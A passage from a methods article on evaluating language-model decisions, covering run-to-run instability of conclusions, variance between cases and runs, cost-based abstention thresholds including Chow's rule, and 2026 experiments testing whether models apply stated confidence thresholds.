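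The same formula gives an upper bound on *q*, the true chance of the other conclusion, when all runs agree. For twenty matching runs, solving (1 − *q*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a *q* of about 0.14. If *q* were higher, twenty matching runs would happen less than 5% of the time, so 14% is the 95% upper bound. With five matching runs, the upper bound is 45%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 matching runs.

These bounds assume that every run is an independent draw under the same conditions. Twenty runs on a hosted service in one afternoon are weak evidence about results the following day, as Suzuki's repeated runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash showed.

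Repeated runs can also identify the conclusion the model gives most often. The more evenly the model splits between two conclusions, the more runs this takes. If the minority conclusion appears 10% of the time, a majority vote of three runs gives the usual conclusion 97% of the time. If it appears 40% of the time, three runs do so only 65% of the time, and it takes about 65 runs to reach 95%.

Yagubyan measured this by drawing smaller groups of runs from the fifty and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all fifty. On average, three runs were enough for a 90% match and eleven for 95%. On the 15 tasks with average flip rates of at least 10%, a 90% match took 15 runs, and even fifty runs fell short of 95%. The paper's abstract states that 15 runs are needed for 95% on such tasks, but its detailed results give 15 as the number for 90%.

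Yagubyan suggests that people who compare models run every comparison 5 to 10 times, then run the unclear ones 20 to 50 times. This saves money, but the first round will miss some cases where the conclusion changes between runs. If a case gives a different conclusion in 10% of runs, that conclusion will more often than not be absent from the first five.

A majority vote also reduces a 51–49 split to "refer". If the accounts department sees only the winning conclusion, it can't tell a close vote from a unanimous one, so the tester should report the split as well.

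### Comparing a run with its own majority

*The Instability of Safety* examines how far a single run can be trusted, using refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Its author sent the model 876 harmful requests with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The table shows how often smaller numbers of runs matched the majority label over the five seeds.

| Temperature | One run | Three runs | Five runs |
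|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 100% |

The fall from 98.7% to 90.3% shows that a single run becomes less reliable as the temperature rises. But the comparison is partly circular, because the run being tested is also one of the five votes that decide the reference. The last column is 100% by construction, as the paper acknowledges. The middle column is also circular, though less so, because three runs that agree already form a majority of the five.

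The effect is large for close cases. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply, a run will match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, but the majority of five new runs only 50% of the time. Most requests in the study were far steadier, so the overall distortion is probably modest. It should be greatest at temperature 1, where more cases are close, so the true fall may be somewhat steeper than the table suggests.

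The average agreement between a single run and the majority of its own group is the same quantity as the average stability, so the one-run column adds no new evidence of instability either. This is why a single run in Yagubyan's experiment matched the fifty-run majority 86.6% of the time, close to the 86.4% left after subtracting the 13.6% flip rate from 100%.

Comparing runs with a majority label taken from those same runs is circular. A tester can avoid this by using one group of runs to set the reference label and a separate group to test against it. The result would still measure only repeatability. *The Instability of Safety* calls the majority label "ground truth", but if a model complied with a dangerous request in all five runs, every run would match that label.

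Some of the apparent flips were errors by the model that labelled the replies. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies, character for character, to 154 of the requests, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, which labelled them, gave mixed labels on 9 of those requests. Labelling errors therefore explain at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 seemed to change its decision at temperature 0. The same check on Llama's replies found one such error in 643. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent.

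When a second model extracts the conclusions, it takes little compute to run that model several times on the same saved reply. If its answers differ, the flip rate partly measures the extractor's own inconsistency.

### Variation between cases and between runs

A model's conclusions vary because cases differ and because runs of the same case differ by chance. To separate these two sources, the tester can score "refer" as 1 and "do not refer" as 0 and calculate the variance, a standard measure of spread.

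In the first table, 52% of runs conclude "refer", so the total variance is 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.250. The variance between runs of the same case is 0.093, which is half the probability that two such runs disagree. Differences between runs therefore account for 37% of the total, and differences between cases for the other 63%. This 63% is Fleiss' kappa, which for a yes-or-no conclusion is the share of variance that lies between cases.

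*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) made such a split for AI agents doing financial research. Each sample contained 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Some samples included a weak but real predictor, and others included none. For each sample, an agent built a forecasting model, then concluded whether its forecasts would beat a simple historical average. Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of the 350 samples, half with a real predictor and half without.

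| Agent | All three runs agree, no predictor | All three runs agree, weak predictor | Two runs disagree | Share of variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% | 46% |

Chance differences between runs accounted for almost as much of the variance in Terra's conclusions as differences between data sets of the same kind. This breakdown of the variance was exploratory and used only 40 samples, so the percentages are uncertain. They depend on both the agent and the samples. Two runs of Sol disagreed only slightly more often than two runs of Opus, but chance accounted for a much larger share of Sol's variance. One likely reason is that Sol seldom claimed success where no predictor existed, so its conclusions varied less from sample to sample and chance made up more of the total.

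Yagubyan similarly found that 44.7% of the variance in scores from 1 to 10 came from differences between repeated scores of the same answer. The answers averaged more than 9, which left little room for differences between them and probably raised this share. Yagubyan attributes the remaining 55.3% to differences in quality. Some of it could instead be consistent bias, since a model that always overrates long answers would score them above short answers of the same quality.

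#### Why more runs do not replace more cases

Suppose the accounts department wants to estimate what share of all its invoice sets the model would refer. With *N* cases and *n* runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

*B* / *N* + *W* / (*N* × *n*)

where *B* is the variance between cases and *W* is the variance between runs. Extra runs reduce only the second term. Using the values from the invented table, 0.156 for *B* and 0.093 for *W*, the typical error (the square root of this variance) is as follows:

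| Cases | Runs per case | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 percentage points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 9.1 percentage points |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 8.8 percentage points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 percentage points |

Two hundred runs are far more informative when they cover 200 cases than when they cover 20. A tester who treats ten runs of each of 20 cases as 200 independent observations will report an error of 3.5 points when the actual error is 9.1. Liu avoids this mistake by treating the sample as the independent unit and using only the first run of each sample for most results.

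However, one run per case can't separate variation between cases from variation between runs. Liu's design is a compromise that limits the total number of runs by running many samples once and a smaller group three times. To find out whether the conclusion about one particular supplier is stable, the department has to repeat that supplier's request, because other suppliers' invoices can't show this.

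### Steady totals, changing cases

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in a total, which is why the steady MemCode scores could not show how many answers had changed.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, tested how models advise on cancer drugs. In each case, the model said whether a proposed drug was suitable for a tumour with a particular genetic alteration. The alteration made the tumour resistant to the drug in 312 cases from their main database and sensitive to it in another 418. A model that takes the alteration into account should endorse the drug more often in the second group. The study's main measure was the gap between the two endorsement rates, calculated within the same genes and levels of evidence.

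To check the effect of sampling, Ashrafi and Daneshjou ran all 730 cases three times at temperature 1 with four models. Each model's rate of endorsing the drug in resistant cases varied by at most 4.8 percentage points between runs. The gap between its endorsement rates in sensitive and resistant cases varied by 1.6 to 8.2 points, depending on the model, but never changed sign. The study's general finding, that these models favour drugs the tumour should respond to, therefore held in all three runs.

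Conclusions on individual cases varied much more between replicates than overall endorsement rates did. All three replicates agreed on 88.8% of the resistant cases for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, and on only 75.6% for GPT-4o, the least consistent. GPT-4o's overall endorsement rates in the same three replicates were 52.9%, 52.2% and 51.9%.

A one-point difference between the totals is unsurprising, even though one case in six changed. If the replicates split on 24.4% of the 312 cases, two replicates will disagree on about 51 cases on average. If each of those cases is equally likely to change in either direction, the net change will typically be about seven cases, or 2 percentage points.

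Rankings are less robust than the signs of the gaps. Every pair of models whose gaps differed by more than ten points kept its order in all three replicates. But Claude Haiku 4.5 changed places with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-4o, whose gaps differed from its own by 1.2 and 6.3 points. Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore do not rank models with similar gaps.

Repeated runs also don't show how far the result would carry over to other genes. The 730 cases involve only 28 genes, and a model may make the same mistake on every case with a familiar gene. To allow for this, the two researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling whole genes instead of single cases. Some of the resulting intervals were wide, such as the 95% interval of −13 to +20 for GPT-4o-mini's gap of 5.3 points, which was far wider than any variation between replicates.

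Small models show even more clearly that total scores can stay stable while individual answers change. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran a general knowledge test ten times with each of several models. At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 61.6% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between runs. But it gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on just half of the questions. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did so on 94%. These models are now old, and the difference may be larger or smaller for newer ones.

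Someone choosing between two models for a hospital can often rely on totals from a single run of many cases, if the models' totals are far enough apart. But a doctor who asks GPT-4o about one patient sees only one conclusion, and a quarter of the resistant cases in the test received a different conclusion in at least one of three runs.

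## How a conclusion should respond to a changed threshold

Unlike repeating a request, raising the decision threshold should change some conclusions. A tester has to work out which ones before judging the replies.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose the accounts department gives the model 1 point for a correct conclusion, takes away λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. If a conclusion has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

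*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores zero, so the model should give the conclusion only if this figure is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + λ) > λ, or

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, *t*. The table applies the formula to the invoices, where the model's estimated probability of fraud is 0.72.

| Penalty for a wrong conclusion (λ) | Threshold | Expected score for concluding "fraudulent" |
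|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.80 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −27.00 |

The model should call the invoices fraudulent at a penalty of 1 and abstain at a penalty of 3 or more.

A threshold *t* corresponds to a penalty of λ = *t* / (1 − *t*). Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 triples the penalty, while the smaller step from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by eleven. Equal steps in the threshold therefore imply very unequal changes in the harm of a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty itself from 0.1 to 100, which corresponds to thresholds from 0.09 to 0.99.

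The penalty can easily fail to match the stated threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the same formula but prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, and Moon used the correct value of 3 when testing that wording. With a penalty of 2, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining once the probability of being correct exceeds 0.67. A model that was 70% sure would therefore be told to abstain even though the scoring rule favored answering.

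A wrong decision close to the threshold loses few points. Wang and colleagues show that a wrong decision's expected loss is the margin multiplied by 1 + λ. At a penalty of 3, the invoices have a margin of 0.03, so calling them fraudulent loses 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 points compared with abstaining. At a penalty of 9, the margin is 0.18 and the loss is 1.80. A test that counts every wrong decision equally gives too much weight to those close to the threshold.

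### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input. As Hellman and Raviv (1970) summarise it in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, the system should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal.

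Suppose a wrong conclusion has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a loss of *c*. A conclusion with probability *p* of being correct has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the system should give it when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is above 1 − *c*. If a wrong conclusion costs the accounts department £500 and an auditor's review of an undecided set costs £100, then *c* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.80. The uncertainty tolerance equals *c*, so the department can calculate it by dividing the cost of a review by the cost of a wrong conclusion.

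For a yes-or-no case, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule as the same three-way rule used for the invoices, with 1 − *c* as the upper threshold and *c* as the lower one. If the auditor charged more than £250, the undecided band would disappear, because the more likely conclusion always has at least an even chance of being right, and choosing it would cost less on average than the review.

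Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general-purpose tests, because harm varies with the problem, application and users. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even an arbitrary one. If the instruction includes the threshold, one model can be the best at every threshold. Otherwise, a bold model will do better under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty, so their ranking will depend on a threshold that neither model was given.

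*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates commercial systems that look up documents before answering. It subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.80, but does not tell the systems about the penalty. The scores therefore reflect only each product's usual caution.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that Chow's rule also needs correct probabilities to give the best trade-off between errors and refusals. The study proposes separate thresholds for different classes when the probabilities contain errors. For example, if a model regularly overstates the probability of fraud, the department could require 0.85 for "fraudulent" and still accept 0.80 for "honest". A model can therefore apply its threshold perfectly and still make worse decisions than one with a corrected threshold.

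### Credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues changed their scoring in a 2026 article in *Nature*. As Moon describes it, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*. Answering has an expected score of *p* and abstaining has a certain score of *t*, so answering pays when *p* is above *t*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another scale, with 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At a threshold of 0.75, the scores are:

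| Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Gain from answering when *p* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Scaled penalty | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the "penalty only" scores by 0.25 gives the scaled scores, and adding 0.75 to those gives the scores with credit for abstaining. Neither step changes which decision scores higher, so the cut-off is 0.75 in every row.

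The size of the differences between models does change. With credit for abstaining at a threshold of 0.90, a model that answers everything correctly scores 1 and a model that never answers scores 0.90, so every model worth using scores between 0.90 and 1. Moon reports the same difference between two methods at that threshold as 0.006 with credit for abstaining and 0.063 with the penalty. A reader who sees only the smaller number could easily dismiss the difference.

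Whatever the scale, a scoring rule rewards a model for using a good estimate of *p*, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule doesn't ensure the model has one.

### What has to follow when the threshold rises

The two checks from Moon, on individual cases and on coverage, follow if the model assigns each case a fixed probability. If a compliant model declines a case at a threshold of 0.70, its probability for that case is 0.70 or lower, so it must also decline the case at every higher threshold. Coverage can't rise as the threshold rises, because the model also answers at a lower threshold every case it answers at a higher one.

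The check on individual cases is stricter than the check on coverage. Suppose the model gives a conclusion on six of ten invoice sets at a threshold of 0.50 and on four at 0.75. Coverage has fallen, as it should. But if the model declined one of those four at 0.50, no fixed probability is consistent with both decisions. The tester will notice this only by comparing the model's two decisions on each set.

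Changing the threshold must not reverse the conclusion. Under the three-way rule, a higher threshold may turn "fraudulent" or "honest" into "undecided", but never "fraudulent" into "honest", because the two can't both have a probability above 0.50.

A tester with an answer key can make further checks. Hellman and Raviv note that refusals rise and errors fall as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold can only remove cases from the answered group, so neither wrong nor correct answers can increase in number. If the probabilities are also well calibrated, the share of given answers that are correct should exceed *t*, apart from chance variation in a small sample.

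Testing more thresholds makes the check on individual cases harder to pass by chance. At two thresholds, a case has four possible patterns of answering and declining, and only one (decline, then answer) breaks the rule. A model that decided by coin toss would pass on 75% of cases. With five thresholds, as in Moon's experiment, 6 of the 32 patterns follow the rule, and the same model would pass on 19%.

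### Why passing is not enough

Suppose the model has a preferred conclusion for each of ten invoice sets, and the probabilities that these conclusions are correct are 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.72, 0.78, 0.82, 0.86, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. The table shows how many conclusions the model would give under six policies. All six policies pass both checks, but only the first complies with the threshold.

| Policy | *t* = 0.50 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.90 |
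|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when *p* is above *t* | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Always answers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a cut-off of 0.80 whatever the request states | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses a cut-off 0.10 below the stated one | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Answers the least certain cases first | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The last policy has the same coverage as the compliant one, but it answers the six least certain sets. At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong conclusion loses 3 points, the compliant policy has an expected score of 3.24 points over the ten sets, while the last policy has an expected score of −1.52.

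A tester needs some measure of *p* to tell these policies apart. Wang and colleagues ask the model for its confidence and calculate how often its decisions match what that confidence implies. This is a better test than coverage, but a result at a single threshold can mislead. In the invented example, a model that always abstains makes the right decision on seven of the ten sets at 0.90 and on none at 0.50. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the probability that guides its decision.

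With an answer key, the tester can look at accuracy instead. On the scale with credit for abstaining, a model's score minus the score for always abstaining equals its coverage multiplied by the difference between its accuracy and the threshold. If the model answers every case at a threshold of 0.90 and gets 80% right, it scores 0.10 less than a model that never answers. The tester can't tell from this loss whether the model ignored the threshold or overestimated its chances of being right.

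### The tipping point

The tipping point is the threshold at which a conclusion changes. For a model that complies with the threshold, the tipping point equals the assessed support, which is 0.72 for the finding of fraud in the invoice case.

Calling a conclusion "robust" means little unless the reader knows which thresholds the tester tried. The finding of fraud holds at thresholds of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, so a tester who tried only these would call it robust. Another who tried 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 on the same invoices with the same model would say it isn't robust. The tipping point is 0.72 in both tests, but the second tester could tell only that it lies between 0.50 and 0.75.

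A verdict at one threshold also hides differences between cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* observes that with a threshold of 0.80, the decision is the same whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. The paper treats this as an advantage, since a program can learn to make the decision without estimating the probability exactly. But if the department later raises its threshold for suspending suppliers to 0.90, then of two cases with support of 0.88 and 0.96, only the second would still lead to suspension. Reporting the tipping points would let the department apply its new threshold without another test.

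A tipping point of 0.72 can also be expressed as a penalty of 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6. The finding of fraud is worth acting on as long as a false finding does less than 2.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. An auditor with no numerical threshold in mind may find that easier to judge than whether 72% is enough.

With an external threshold, the tipping point is the score the model returned. If the threshold is part of the instruction, the tester has to run the request at several thresholds to find where the conclusion changes. Suppose the model concludes "fraudulent" at 0.50 and abstains at 1.00. Trying 0.75 next halves the range, and after six such steps the range is narrower than 0.01. If the model's decisions at the same threshold vary from run to run, each step needs repeated runs.

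Some conclusions change more than once as the threshold rises. If the model concludes "fraudulent" at 0.60, abstains at 0.70 and concludes "fraudulent" again at 0.80, the tester should report the whole sequence. A search that repeatedly halves the range could miss the second change, so it helps to test a few widely spaced thresholds first.

For a large set of cases, the coverage at any threshold is the share of cases whose tipping point lies above it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, describes a similar curve that plots accuracy against the share of refusals as the penalty for refusing varies. This curve makes it quick to choose a threshold for a new penalty.

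Moon estimates a related quantity, the model's effective threshold, by holding the stated threshold fixed and telling the model how likely its answer is to be correct. The effective threshold is the probability at which the model switches from abstaining to answering. If the stated threshold is 0.75 but the model starts answering at 0.60, it is applying a more lenient standard than it was given.

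### A model that always abstains

A model can pass both of Moon's checks by always abstaining, which is sometimes the right policy. In one of Moon's tests, a small model declined 483 of 500 factual questions at a threshold of 0.50. When it had to answer those 483, it got only 32% right.

An answer key can show that abstention is excessive. When a well-calibrated model complies with a threshold of 0.75, each case it declines has at least a 25% chance of being wrong if the model is made to answer. So its error rate when it answers everything must be at least a quarter of its abstention rate. Hellman and Raviv derive the general form:

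abstention rate ≤ error rate without abstention / (1 − *t*)

If the model is wrong on 10% of invoice sets when it has to decide every one, it should abstain on at most 40% of them at a threshold of 0.75. A model that abstains on all of them is either underestimating its own accuracy or not applying the threshold. The formula can't distinguish between these two causes, and at a threshold of 0.90 the limit rises to 100%, so abstaining every time would no longer exceed it.

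Yes-or-no questions allow a test without an answer key. The more likely of the two conclusions always has a probability of at least 0.50, so a compliant model must give a conclusion at any threshold below that. Abstaining at a threshold of 0.40 is therefore an error, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the two conclusions. This test doesn't work for open questions such as "Who designed this bridge?", where even the best guess may have a probability of 0.10.

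### When the support moves with the threshold

The assumption of fixed probabilities fails if the stated threshold changes how the model assesses the case. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.70, the model reads the invoices quickly, puts the support at 0.68 and abstains. At 0.90, it compares the bank details with other suppliers' accounts, finds a match, raises the support to 0.93 and concludes "fraudulent". The model fails the check on individual cases because it answered at the higher threshold after abstaining at the lower one. Yet it applied the threshold correctly both times, and many managers would want an employee to look harder when a mistake would be more serious.

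The opposite change is harder to notice. If merely mentioning a threshold of 0.90 lowers the model's support from 0.93 to 0.85, the model will abstain and pass both checks. Its conclusion will seem to change at a lower threshold than the evidence justifies.

Testers can look for such shifts by asking for the model's confidence at every threshold. Wang and colleagues did this with ten models and found that stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. That supports the assumption for those models, to the extent that their stated confidence reflects the probabilities they use. Alternatively, testers can save one analysis of the invoices and ask the model to decide from that text at each threshold. This prevents the model from gathering different evidence each time, though it could still weigh the same evidence differently.

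### A conclusion that never changes

If the model concludes "fraudulent" at every threshold from 0.50 to 0.90, the support for that conclusion may be above 0.90, or the model may be ignoring the threshold, and the replies would look the same in both cases. If the conclusion changes when the tester raises the threshold to 0.99, that would show that the model responds to the threshold. If it doesn't change, the tester has learned little, because the support could be above 0.99 too.

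Weakening the evidence is more informative. The tester could remove the change of bank details from the file and repeat the request at the same thresholds. The finding of fraud would then rest only on four invoices just under the signature limit, so its tipping point should fall. If the model now abstains above some threshold, the original conclusion probably held because the evidence was strong. If it still concludes "fraudulent" at 0.90, it is probably ignoring the threshold or badly overestimating the strength of the remaining evidence. Asking for its confidence in the weakened case can help separate these explanations, since a model that reports 0.65 and still concludes "fraudulent" at a threshold of 0.90 isn't acting on its reported confidence.

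## Whether models apply the threshold they are given

Three experiments published in 2026 tested whether language models apply a threshold stated in their instructions, and their main findings seem to conflict. In one, raising the penalty for a wrong answer hardly changed how often models abstained. In another, GPT-4o abstained more when its instructions demanded more confidence. In the third, a single line offering the reply "I abstain" had a far larger effect than the threshold. All three used questions with known answers, so the researchers could also check whether models abstained on the right questions.

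### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues gave ten models a scoring rule with each question and varied only λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. They prompted each model for its best answer and a numerical confidence but didn't state a threshold. The model had to infer the threshold from the penalty. For example, a penalty of 10 calls for at least 91% confidence.

The hardest questions were 128 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems that these models mostly get wrong, so the best policy under a large penalty was to abstain on most of them. Instead, the models answered nearly all of them, and their abstention rates barely changed across the range of penalties.

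Wang and colleagues measure the failure with policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model's decision whether to answer matches its stated confidence. Consistency was high for penalties up to 5, where answering was usually the consistent choice, and fell sharply at penalties of 10 or more. The table shows some results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, and a model that never answered would score zero.

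| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from the model's decisions | Score with an external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
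| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

For the last column, the researchers disregarded each model's decision and applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. This recovered most of the loss for GPT-5-mini and almost all of it for GPT-5-nano. Both models' stated confidence contained useful information that their decisions had not reflected.

Even so, none of the ten models reached a score of zero, so each would have done better by never answering. An external threshold can't correct confidence that is too high. GPT-4.1-mini reported 91% confidence on average, although its score implies that at most about one in seven of its answers was correct.

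High policy consistency can also come from overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency of the ten models, but it still had the lowest score when the researchers applied the external threshold. It probably claimed near certainty so often that its decisions to answer counted as consistent.

GPT-5-nano shows the opposite on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Under large penalties, its decisions matched its stated confidence on only 2% of questions, because it answered despite reporting about 81% confidence on average. But its decisions were reasonable, because its stated confidence was too low. It was right well over 90% of the time, and following its stated confidence would have lowered its score slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002.

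Wang and colleagues also explicitly instructed models to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain, but abstention barely changed. Both versions of the prompt asked for a "best answer", which may have encouraged models to give one whatever the penalty.

### Stating the threshold as a confidence level

A team mostly from Google DeepMind found a clearer response in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

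In phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four answers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 63.7% right. The team measured GPT-4o's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, corrected using another 1,000 questions.

Phase 2 added a fifth option for abstaining, along with advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from phase 1 predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or subject. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, although nobody had given it a threshold.

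Phase 3 tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. The team averaged the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, over 25 questions where it was confident and over 25 where it was not. They then added the difference between these averages to the model's activity on new questions, or subtracted it. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The team estimated that about two thirds of this effect came from changes in the model's confidence in the possible answers, and another quarter from changes in how it turned confidence into a decision.

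In Phase 4, the team introduced a stated threshold, *T*%. They instructed the model to estimate privately the probability that its answer was correct. If the estimate was above *T*%, the model should give the number of its answer. If it was below, the model should reply "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The team ran all 1,000 questions at every threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

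GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answers it still gave became more accurate by about 1.1 percentage points with each step. The threshold influenced its decisions about as much as its confidence did.

GPT-4o did not follow the threshold it was given. Moon reports that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. One of the four answers was always correct, so the most likely answer had a probability of at least 25%, and a model that followed the threshold would have answered every question.

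The team's fitted model shows how far GPT-4o was from compliance at other thresholds. It puts the point where GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence, that point is a threshold of about 46%. Solving for confidence instead, GPT-4o needed about 60% confidence to be as likely as not to answer at a threshold of 10%, and about 82% at a threshold of 50%.

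The change was also gradual. When GPT-4o is 80% confident on a question, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increases its chance of abstaining from about 53% to 80%, according to the fitted model. A language model that followed the threshold would go from never abstaining to always abstaining.

The team chose the other models in the experiment partly for their willingness to abstain. It excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because the model had abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. Gemma rarely abstained with GPT-4o's phase 4 prompt, so the team tried 20 rewordings and used one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The results therefore show what a model can do with a prompt that gets it to abstain, but they are weaker evidence of how an untried model would respond to a threshold.

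### Naming abstention as a possible reply

Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering a way to abstain. The main tests used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. The questions were short and factual, with no answer options.

The basic prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below *t*, and stated the credit for abstaining. The other version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 questions. The first two rows are the final versions of two of the main models, and the last three are other models Moon tested.

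| Model | Rule only, *t* = 0.50 | Rule only, *t* = 0.90 | With the added line, *t* = 0.50 | With the added line, *t* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

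At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, so on average the models answered more questions when the standard was stricter.

The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Because the line also restricts the form of the reply, Moon tested whether that restriction caused the increase. At a threshold of 0.75, asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%. Giving permission to say "I don't know", without stating a threshold, raised abstention to 55%. The increase therefore probably comes from naming abstention as a possible reply.

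Abstention was already at 93%, so a higher threshold had little room to raise it. This ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because four of the additional models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

#### Decisions that no fixed estimate can explain

Under the basic rule, the checkpoints also failed the check on individual cases, with failure rates across five thresholds ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% of questions and averaging 13.5%. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints had by far the highest rates. Moon used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these reversals, but the stated threshold may have changed a model's estimate of its own accuracy.

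With the added line, at most 7.6% of any checkpoint's decisions broke the rule. As Moon points out, a model that gives nearly all its answers less than an even chance of being correct would comply by abstaining nearly every time. But the models' stated confidence doesn't fit that explanation. When Moon asked the final version of OLMo 3 how likely its answers were to be correct, it put 93% of them at 90% or higher. With the added line, the same model abstained on 97% of questions at a threshold of 0.50. A hidden estimate may justify this, but the model wasn't following the confidence it reported.

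Under the basic rule, too, stated confidence poorly predicted whether the checkpoints answered. On average, they answered about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. The difference would be 100 points for a model that always answered when its stated confidence was above the threshold and never when it was below.

### Supplying the probability

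A model could fail to apply a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its accuracy or because it doesn't compare that estimate with the threshold. To test only the comparison, Moon supplied the probability. On 50 questions, the prompt gave each checkpoint its own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", then stated the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

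The supplied probabilities ranged from 20% to 95%. At probabilities from 60% to 85%, a model that follows the threshold answers when it is 0.50 and abstains when it is 0.90. At 20%, 40% and 95%, its decision is the same for both thresholds. Moon calculated how much the higher threshold lowered the chance of answering in the cases where the decision should change. Moon then subtracted the drop in the cases where it should not change, to remove any general reluctance to answer caused by the higher number.

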